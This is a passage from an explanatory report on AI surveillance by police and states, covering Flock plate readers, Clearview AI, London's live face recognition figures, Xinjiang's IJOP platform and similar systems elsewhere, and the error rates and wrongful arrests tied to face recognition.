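Other officers searched for people they knew. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in a few months. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news, lists four officers who faced charges or resigned over misuse of plate-reader data. The logs make it possible to prove such misuse, but someone first has to compare them with case files, because an officer can type "investigation" as the reason for any search.

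In 2025 Flock removed forces in Illinois, California and Virginia from the national pool, began blocking some searches that mentioned immigration or abortion, and paused trial projects with federal agencies. Officers can get around the filter by typing a false reason for the search.

Many cities decided that these changes were not enough. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Los Angeles police ended their contract in July. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) links the cancellations to concern about access by federal immigration officials. San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock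 The USA (*San Diego Ends Flock Contract*, 2026).

These places are still a small share of Flock's customers, which include more than 5,000 police agencies. Cancelling a contract doesn't always end plate reading, because a city can hire one of Flock's competitors. But Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its readers in August and has decided not to hire another company, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

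### New York's shared screen

Flock pools one kind of record from many towns, while the New York Police Department's (NYPD) Domain Awareness System covers a single city and combines footage from thousands of public and private cameras with plate reads, emergency calls, crime reports, arrest records and warrants. The department built the system with Microsoft and announced it in 2012. The first version was for counterterrorism in Lower Manhattan, but the department later put the system on every officer's phone.

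An officer on the way to an emergency call can see earlier calls from the same address, who there has an outstanding warrant, and what nearby cameras are filming. Under the department's rules, video is normally kept for 30 days and plate records are kept for five years. A detective can look up where the nurse's car was on a Thursday four years ago, though the footage of her will have been deleted. The department says the system does not run face recognition itself, but a detective can send a still from its video to a separate unit, which normally searches it against arrest photos.

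In 2017, members of the NYPD team behind the system estimated that it saved the department at least $50 million a year in staff time. The estimate did not measure the system's effect on crime.

### Searching the public web for a face

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photos from social media, news sites and other public web pages, and sells police a service that searches them for a matching face. Each result links to the page the photo came from, which often names the person. The company had about three billion images when Kashmir Hill revealed the scale of its work in The New York Times in January 2020. By 2023 its chief executive was claiming that it had 30 billion images and that US police had run nearly a million searches.

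Arrest photos cover people the police have already dealt with, and licence photos cover drivers. Clearview's database can include the nurse only because a friend once posted a picture of her at a birthday party.

Each police force sets its own rules for using Clearview, and at first many had none. BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that employees of more than 1,800 publicly funded agencies had used or tried the software by February 2020, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. Clearview tells police to treat its results as leads that need confirmation.

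### Live face recognition in London

London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police (Met), publishes far more about its searches than the American forces do. Its watchlists hold about 18,000 people, and it set the threshold at 0.64 for every deployment in 2026. After an alert, officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), describes the Met's rules for using the cameras. The Met may use them at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect certain public events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A senior officer has to judge each deployment proportionate. The software immediately deletes the embedding of anyone who does not match the watchlist. The Met deletes the watchlist within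 24 hours and the ordinary video within 31 days.

The Met defines crime hotspots broadly. It divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides, and a hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that policing area. Between a quarter and a half of all hexagons could qualify, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the two measures were unrelated, the share would be 1 − 0.75², or 44%. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the policy as clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the court refused to admit expert evidence about how much of London the rules cover because the legal question was whether the rules constrained officers' choices.

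The latest official figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October. Of these, 280 were at crime hotspots and 15 were at events, so none relied on intelligence about where a particular person would be. The table compares the 2026 totals with those for September 2024 to September 2025, from the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

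| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | About 3,100 | About 3,100 |

The face counts estimate how many times someone walked past, so a commuter who passes twice is counted twice. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the 2026 total implies more than 80 billion comparisons.

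### What counts as a false alert

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets the standard definitions for forces in England and Wales, calls an alert false if the operator decides from the pictures alone that the software has matched two different people. It becomes a "confirmed false alert" if officers speak to the person and find that the match was wrong. The 2026 log lists all 17 of its false alerts as confirmed. If the Met uses the College's definitions, officers spoke to all 17 people.

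The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera. In 2026 it was 17 out of 4.65 million, or about 0.0004%, which describes the risk to the nurse as she walks past. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. The software produced 2,878 alerts in 2026, and 17 of them were false, which is about 0.6%, or one in 170.

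Neither figure is complete. The log lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were false, the share of false alerts would rise only to about 2.3%. The log also has clerical errors, including a rate for one Uxbridge deployment that is a hundred times too low. More importantly, the log doesn't record people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. The Met can estimate how often this happens only by testing, for example by adding its own staff to a watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

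In 2026 about 52% of true alerts led to an arrest, and the other 1,382 ended in another outcome or in no action. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that most people flagged in the 2024–25 figures were not wanted for arrest. Some of these stops have a purpose, since the watchlist includes people under court orders. In one case officers stopped a registered sex offender and found that he was hiding his browsing history in breach of an order, and the court sent him to prison. But a true alert can also lead police to stop someone who has kept to every condition of their order.

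In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and search about a million custody photos, according to Crow's Nest. This is close to what ICE does with Mobile Fortify, although the Met's database contains photos of people the police have detained, rather than everyone with a passport.

### Why arrests do not measure prevention

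The Met's figures are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they do not measure how many crimes the cameras prevented. An arrest made using the cameras prevents a crime only if the person would otherwise have committed one before officers caught them another way. The officers beside the camera might also have made arrests if they had been doing other police work.

Arrest totals depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. The Met made 16 arrests after scanning about 28,600 faces in Brixton on 17 July 2026, but only one after scanning almost as many near Leicester Square on 6 August. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests. At the Met's average number of arrests per face scanned,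 the trial would have produced about 160.

The Met has also claimed that the technology reduces crime. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tested fixed cameras in Croydon, a busy town centre in south London. Police made 170 arrests, and crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*, published by the IET, a professional body for engineers. Violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

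Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Met chose Croydon partly because of its high crime rate. This makes the comparison unreliable. Suppose a town centre averages 1,000 crimes per half-year, with some random variation. Police are most likely to choose it after a bad half-year of, say, 1,100. If the next half-year is average, crime falls by 9% even if the cameras have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The Met's hotspot scores use three years of crime counts, which evens out much of the random variation, but its other criterion, rapidly rising crime, will tend to pick places at a peak.

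Officers also accompanied the cameras, and visible patrols in crime hotspots can reduce crime by themselves, so even a real fall in Croydon might have happened with the same patrols but no software. Crime may also have been falling across London for other reasons. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that in January 2026 the Met gave face recognition some of the credit for the city's record-low murder rate. A citywide figure is too crude to test that claim. London's police record roughly 900,000 crimes a year, so if each of the 1,496 arrests in 2026 had prevented two crimes, the total would have fallen by less than half a percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

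An arrest can be worth making even if it prevents no further crime, because alleged victims are entitled to a trial. Police in Croydon, for example, found a man wanted for rape and a woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault more than 20 years earlier.

### What the controlled studies found

A better test compares the change in places with cameras to the change in similar places without them:

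$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{crimes after} / \text{crimes before, with cameras}}{\text{crimes after} / \text{crimes before, without cameras}} - 1$$

Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5%, a ratio of 0.895, but the Met's published figure compares Croydon only with its own past. If crime in a similar town centre had fallen by 6% over the same period, the relative fall in Croydon would be 4.8% (0.895/0.94 = 0.952). If crime there had also fallen by 10.5%, the cameras would appear to have had no effect.

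Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies with comparison areas in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019). Across 76 evaluations, crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras relative to places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at 37%, and was about 12% in residential areas. The review found no significant effect on violent crime.

This review is the strongest evidence that watching public places can prevent crime, and it mostly concerns ordinary cameras without AI. Effects were larger where staff actively watched the screens than where the cameras only recorded, which gives some reason to expect more from software that can watch every screen. But a guard who sees a man trying car doors can send someone at once, while software that raises hundreds of false alerts may not get the same response. The results also fit poorly with the usual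 argument for AI surveillance, because cameras worked best against theft from parked cars, while police and vendors usually point to murders and rapes.

In *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues used data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They compared changes in cities that adopted face recognition with changes in cities that had not yet adopted it. Felony violence and homicide fell in the adopting cities relative to the others, and the researchers found no sign that the technology had widened racial gaps in arrests for violence.

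The study is more informative than any count of arrests, because it measures crime and has a comparison group. But no one assigned the technology to cities at random. A city that buys face recognition may also hire more detectives or install more cameras in the same budget, and the study can separate the effects only if its data include those changes. The year of adoption is also a poor measure of use, since one department might run ten searches a week and another ten a year. Most of these searches were of photos from investigations, so the result can't be applied to live cameras on a London street.

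Randomised evidence on plate readers is older and less encouraging. Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to some crime hotspots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions and found no detectable reduction in crime compared with the other hotspots. Those patrols used a few readers on police cars and checked plates mainly against lists of stolen vehicles. Flock's network may do better because it covers far more roads and lets detectives search past sightings of vehicles. It may also help solve crimes without deterring anyone, particularly if offenders use stolen plates or don't know the cameras are there.

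### A shooting in a park

The best argument for collecting records about everyone is that police can't know in advance whose record they will need. Hill's article describes a case from February 2019, when the Indiana State Police were trying out Clearview. Two men fought in a park, and one shot the other while a bystander filmed. Clearview matched the gunman's face from that footage to a social media video with his name in the caption, and police solved the case within 20 minutes of using the app.

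The man had no driving licence and no arrests as an adult, so a search of government photos would have failed. Clearview could find him only because it had copied pictures of enormous numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. A database limited to suspects would not have included him, because he wasn't a suspect until that day.

The case is good evidence that Clearview can identify a suspect quickly, but weaker evidence that the police needed it to solve the crime. They had a surviving victim, at least one witness and a clear picture of the gunman, which they could have published or shown to people near the park. These methods might have taken days, leaving an armed man free in the meantime, or they might have failed.

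Other police work requires collecting much less data. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met's cameras found a man of no fixed address whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. The police knew who he was and needed to find him. They had to scan everyone who passed, but they did not have to keep anyone else's embedding. A plate reader can look for a stolen car similarly, by comparing each plate with a list and discarding those that don't match.

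| System | What it keeps about people nobody suspects | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| London's live face recognition | Ordinary video, but no embeddings | Up to 31 days |
| Flock | Photo, plate, time and place of each passing vehicle | 30 days by default |
| Domain Awareness System | Video and plate records | 30 days for video, five years for plates |
| Clearview AI | Photos from the web and their embeddings | No fixed limit |

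Keeping records helps when police learn only afterwards which car or face matters, as in the Indiana shooting. How long police need to keep the records depends on how soon they learn this. A detective investigating a robbery will usually want the plates from that street within days, so a 30-day limit preserves most of the benefit. New York's five-year retention period might help with an occasional cold case, but the department would have to keep years of records on every other driver's movements.

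## How are they used where people have few legal protections?

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, began using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in about 2016. The platform collects data on everyone in the region and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Officials sent many of those people to camps without a trial. The people of Xinjiang could not challenge the platform in court, as Londoners have challenged the Met's cameras, or cancel it, as American cities can cancel a contract with Flock.

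About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Riots in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government detained up to a million people, by credible estimates, in the campaign against terrorism that followed.

### What the Xinjiang platform collects and flags

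Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officials use with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. The resulting 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, is therefore strong evidence of the app's instructions to officials. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so they could not see how the central system worked.

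The platform draws on street cameras, some with face recognition, and on devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints also read these codes from the phones of people who think they are only showing a card or their face. Petrol stations scan drivers' identity cards, and the platform also receives electricity readings and parcel records. Officials collect other details, such as blood type and height, during home visits. The authorities have also taken DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

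China's national identity number makes these records easy to link. When every file includes that number, an agency hardly needs the probabilities that Splink calculates.

The platform then looks for irregularities and sends an official to ask about them:

| What the platform detects | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether it has new appliances, is renovating, farms, or has "no explanation" |
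| The person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner | Whether the driver borrowed or bought the car |
| A phone goes "off-grid" | Why, and whether its user seems suspicious |
| Someone has been abroad "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
| Someone's relative has a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people for special attention. It classed not socialising with neighbours and often avoiding the front door as suspicious. If the nurse had switched off her phone before a protest, an official could have visited her home for that reason alone.

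Many of these rules take the simple form "if A, then investigate B", which needs no AI. AI helps mainly to collect data, by recognising faces and vehicles on camera.

An Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), reports that administrators also used the platform's data for a cruder ranking of people as high, medium or low risk. They often used a 100-point score, deducting points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. The investigation relies partly on leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software powered the platform. Reporters checked this material against phone numbers and public records, according to The Independent.

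### From a flag to a camp

When a flagged person reaches a checkpoint, the app can direct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. ChinaFile's *Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions* (2020) describes how this happened to Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington. In 2019, an alarm sounded when she scanned her card and face at the entrance to a shopping mall, and guards pulled her aside.

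A secret bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists shows how often a flag led to detention. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, more than twenty times the 706 (3%) they formally arrested. Together, the two groups make up 67% of the list. Officials could not find some of the others, and some had died while other people kept using their identity cards. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that the authorities thought almost everyone on the list worth detaining. That may be true, but the numbers alone don't prove it.

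Another leaked file lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and the reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that one woman, "Ms. T", was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When researchers called the number, her sister answered. The file gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but contains no allegation that any of these people committed or planned violence. Four in five of them were detained because of something a relative had done. The rest, about 2% of the whole list, had themselves downloaded or shared "terrorist" or "extremist" material.

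Officials also considered detainees' relatives when deciding whom to release. *The Karakax List*, a study of a third leaked file, found that the file covers 311 people who had been in camps. All of them were related to someone who had gone abroad and not returned.

These documents show whom officials detained and what reasons they recorded, but the evidence for how they made the decisions is testimony. One official told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led them to detain drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and "people who are lazy". Later, exhausted staff asked leading questions and cleared nearly everyone. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told the AP that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". Officers who doubted a flag also had reason to keep quiet, since officials considered disloyal were themselves detained in the campaign.

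All this took a lot of labour. According to Kang, Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers, and Human Rights Watch counts another 200,000 officials sent to visit homes. If they all served at once, there was about one officer or official for every 83 of the region's roughly 25 million people. The Stasi, counting informants, had one person for every 59 East Germans.

The Chinese government called the leaked bulletins "pure fabrication". It describes the camps as vocational training centres for preventing terrorism, and said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without an attack. The Xinjiang government told the AP that it uses surveillance against terrorists and criminals and does not target any ethnic group. The earlier attacks were real, and mass detention may have prevented some later ones. But the state detained up to a million people, so a fall in attacks can't show that the platform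 picked out the dangerous ones, and the Aksu file suggests that it mostly did not.

### The rest of China

The company that built the Xinjiang platform built a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, according to a 2020 procurement document that Human Rights Watch found. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government purchasing records to show that police are buying AI face and body recognition in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong as well as Xinjiang. The study uses more than 300,000 records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records are good evidence of what police bought, but they don't show how well the technology works.

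Elsewhere, police concentrate on "key persons", people they consider likely to cause trouble. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. The state receives their train bookings, hotel bookings, calls and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to travel to Beijing to complain 20 times in recent years, but men have seized them, often before they set off. According to police records, stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning" cost about $37,000, far more than software to watch one household would cost.

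*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes the bureaucracy behind this surveillance as fragmented and says Xi Jinping has not managed to unify it. The report describes AI platforms as a way to work around these divisions that may also create new weaknesses.

LLMs have also made it possible to monitor languages that few police officers can read. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese state is developing and in some cases testing models that analyse opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in text, audio and video. The state is paying for this work because commercial models such as DeepSeek handle these languages too poorly, and companies have little reason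 to improve them.

AI also does much of the censoring online, and can delete banned posts within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. Censorship can also be built into a model's answers. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that researchers showed an Alibaba model a photo of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang, and the model described people holding signs with "incorrect statements".

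Hong Kong turned on face recognition across its SmartView street cameras on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists tracking suspects, reading licence plates and monitoring crowds among the uses. The police promised in a state newspaper to delete personal data within six months and have a person review every flag, but they also listed national security as one of the system's purposes (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). Hong Kong courts have jailed peaceful opposition politicians under the national security law, so that purpose can cover much more than terrorism.

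The official case for AI policing is that it makes people safer. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of growing safety. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the Met's figures for Croydon, and outsiders can't check the count. Vendors make bolder claims. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes companies at a Beijing police exhibition selling cameras that they said could measure a suspect's "core motivation".

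### There is no national citizen score

In China, "social credit" refers to several separate schemes, most of which concern businesses or people who break particular rules. The government does not give every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour, though many people believe it does.

The best-known part of China's social credit system is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who have not obeyed court judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, among other things. Human Rights Watch used this blacklist to check the Aksu file, and found two of the file's nearly 200 identity numbers on the blacklist. Some towns have also tried points schemes. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started residents at 1,000 points, but its scheme did not lead to a national score. Sesame Credit, which people often mistake for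 a state score, belongs to a private company, Ant Group.

Police in Xinjiang used 100-point scores to decide whom to detain. The scores were regional, but a person in Shanghai with no score can still be a "key person" whom police stop at a railway station.

### Moscow: protesters and conscripts

Cameras record faces in Moscow's streets and in its metro, where the system is called Sfera. The software can identify people using passport and other government databases. Police link faces to records of past protests or missed military call-ups and add them to a watchlist, so the system does little to rank people itself. Officers then stop the people on the list, often at metro stations.

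A 2023 Reuters investigation reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras were important in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. One case reached the European Court of Human Rights. Nikolay Glukhin had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro in 2019, and police traced him from pictures online and arrested him days later. The court accepted that police had used face recognition, partly because the government did not expressly deny it.

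*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 people identified through Sfera. Former protesters also described arrests just before public holidays, when no protest had begun. This evidence is mostly testimony, while the evidence of use against conscripts relies more on an official's statement. In 2023 the head of Moscow's recruitment office told the state news agency TASS that the city would use its cameras to find conscripts. Nobody outside the government knows how many it has found. The cameras also help catch criminals and find missing people, which is how city officials present them.

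### Iran: a text message to the car's owner

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in 2022 and protests spread across the country, police moved some enforcement from officers to cameras. They said this would avoid confrontations in the street.

Cars are the best-documented target. A camera or an informer records a woman with uncovered hair in a car, and police use the number plate to find the owner's phone number. They count earlier offences and text the owner a warning. Repeat offenders can lose the car. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that police and approved members of the public could submit plates through an app called Nazer, which by then also covered taxis and ambulances.

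A police spokesman said in June 2023 that in two months the police had sent almost a million warnings, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts, Amnesty International reported. There is less evidence that face recognition is used. An official announced plans for it in 2022, and the UN mission cited reports of its use at the gate of a Tehran university. The car system works without face recognition, and it punishes the owner even if someone else was driving or it was a passenger who wasn't wearing a headscarf.

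### The West Bank: green, yellow or red

Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule and cannot vote for the government that controls the checkpoints. In Hebron, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), cameras at checkpoints photograph them as they approach, and a system called Red Wolf searches for each face in a database that contains only Palestinians. It links the face to a security record and shows the soldier a colour. Green means let the person pass, yellow means hold them, and red means arrest them. Red Wolf can also add faces that are not yet in the database.

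Soldiers have also added to the records with a phone app called Blue Wolf. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that units competed to photograph the most Palestinians, with prizes such as a night off.

Most of this comes from former soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group, and from residents' accounts and Amnesty's own observation of the cameras. The soldiers had used the systems, but they could not know how the software worked or how many people it had stopped. The army told the Post that its operations were part of fighting terrorism and improving Palestinians' lives, and would not discuss its capabilities. A fast scan may shorten some queues, and Palestinian attackers have killed Israelis in Hebron, but Israeli settlers in the city do not have to pass through Red Wolf.

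### Who buys and who supplies

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance, according to Ryan and colleagues. The most careful count of its customers is still Steven Feldstein's for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, which found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries in 2019 and American suppliers in 32. Feldstein counted any country that public sources showed had such technology, including for face recognition, policing or "smart city" projects. The list therefore includes democracies, and the total doesn't show how many governments have copied China's surveillance in Xinjiang. The count is also seven years old. Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, mentions exports to more than 20 countries, but that figure refers to police devices shown at a trade fair.

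Kang reports that China has sold surveillance technology to Russia and Iran. Franco (2026), in *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*, argues that the Taliban are getting the surveillance model China uses in Xinjiang, but this is a commentary and weaker evidence than a contract.

China learned much of this from American companies. IBM licensed Landasoft to sell IBM's police analysis software, i2, in China. Landasoft later built its own version, which a project manager described in a leaked email as "developed based on i2". IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 being sold to Xinjiang's police. Other suppliers included Dell, Cisco and Intel, which say they followed export rules.

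Sales by American companies slowed from 2019, after sanctions and public anger over Xinjiang. Kondi finds that Chinese police now buy mainly through domestic distributors, especially the three big telecoms companies, and that the sanctioned camera makers Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers. Sanctions on named manufacturers can do little when China mostly supplies its own market. But in 2025 the police systems that track the Yangs still ran on Intel and Nvidia chips and used Oracle database software.

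## How often are these systems wrong, and what happens then?

Face recognition software makes mistakes, though officers in Xinjiang heard that computers cannot lie. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every developer's software on the same large sets of photos and measures how often each program produces a false match or misses a true one.

For one-to-many searches, the miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return somebody anyway. A false positive rate of 0.001 means one in a thousand of these latter searches returns the wrong person.

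With good photos, the best programs rarely fail. Software from NEC, whose face recognition CBP uses, missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 0.001, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Competing software from IDEMIA found the right person 99.88% of the time in a 2023 test with 12 million faces (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios and had cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but the older figures probably understate how accurate the best software now is.

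### Mugshots and street cameras

These results come from favourable conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present who can make them face the camera and take off their hats. A street camera films people from above while they are moving, half turned away or in shadow, and a distant face may cover only a few dozen pixels. The embedding then depends more on the angle and blur and less on the face, so the right person's score drops closer to the scores of strangers.

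Face recognition programs can fail to recognize people just because their heads are turned. Paravision's *Performance Assessment* (2020), a vendor's summary of NIST results, describes a test with photos taken from the side. Paravision's program, then the best in the world at this task, missed 39% of people at a false positive rate of 0.001. Lowering the threshold cut the misses to 11% but raised the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.1. Newer programs do better, but lowering the threshold still reduces misses at the expense of more false positives.

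Detectives often search without setting a threshold, which NIST (2021) calls "investigation". Such a search always returns a full list of candidates, so NIST's low false positive rates don't apply to it.

### Rare targets and large databases

Most of a system's alerts can be wrong even when its error rate is low, if few of the people passing the camera are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 80% of wanted people and raises one false alert for every 10,000 others. It finds four of the five and also flags about ten people who are not on the list. Only about 29% of the alerts (four of 14) are right, although the software ignores 99.99% of the people who are not wanted.

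A stricter threshold might find three wanted people and raise one false alert. Three in four alerts would then be correct, but the system would miss two wanted people. London's cameras have a much smaller share of false alerts than either example, about 0.6% in 2026, because the threshold is strict and people on the Met's long watchlist pass the cameras far more often.

The size of the database matters in a similar way. If it holds N faces and each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, the expected number of false matches per search is

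$$E = N \times f$$

With 12 million images and a false-match rate of one in a million, a search yields an average of 12 false matches. The calculation assumes that the person being searched for is not in the database, that the threshold stays the same as the database grows, and that one in a million is the average rate for the people in it. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance of no false match is $e^{-12}$, or about one in 160,000.

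Real comparisons are not independent. A young woman is much more likely to match other young women of the same ethnicity, especially her sisters, so some searches return dozens of strangers and others return none. NIST also finds that wrong candidates tend to score higher in larger databases, which contain more similar people.

At a false match rate of one in a million, the 200 million images that Mobile Fortify reportedly searches would yield about 200 false matches. Clearview's images, which now number more than 60 billion according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, would yield more than 60,000. The operator of either system can show officers fewer matches by raising the similarity threshold or displaying only the top few. But any false matches that remain will be the strangers who look most like the person in the picture, so officers will find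 them the hardest to reject.

### Whose faces produce more errors

In 2019 NIST found that many one-to-one face recognition programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False matches were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for middle-aged people. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos cause much of the difference. Some of the most accurate one-to-many programs showed no measurable gap in false matches between groups.

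British tests show that errors depend heavily on the program and the threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system that London's police use. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by sex or ethnicity at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts. The police now use 0.64.

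The laboratory got much worse results for the software that British forces used to search custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office published them in December 2025. At one setting, these were the shares of searches that wrongly returned somebody:

| Person searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

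The false match rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the average for Black people greatly understates the problem for Black women. The Guardian reported that police leaders raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The forces' complaint had merit, since some of those lost matches would have been correct, but the reversal exposed Black and Asian people to more false matches.

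The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias at suitable settings. *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, from the vendor Paravision, reports a miss rate below 0.65% for every demographic group in a 2023 one-to-one test. That figure doesn't cover false matches, which are the errors that lead police to the wrong person. Better algorithms have probably closed most of the gap under good conditions, but a police force may keep using an old one for years.

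An algorithm with equal error rates across racial groups can still produce unequal results. False matches happen mostly between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many young Black men makes other young Black men more likely to be wrongly flagged. Eight of the ten people the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Ten cases are too few to show whether the cause was the algorithm, the watchlist, the choice of streets or chance.

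### From a match to a jail cell

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky after face recognition software matched him to a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint says that Kilmer's police department allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

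In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. For now, Kilmer can't rely on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and at this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiff's factual claims were true. Other federal judges don't have to follow the ruling, and it leaves open how much corroboration is enough.

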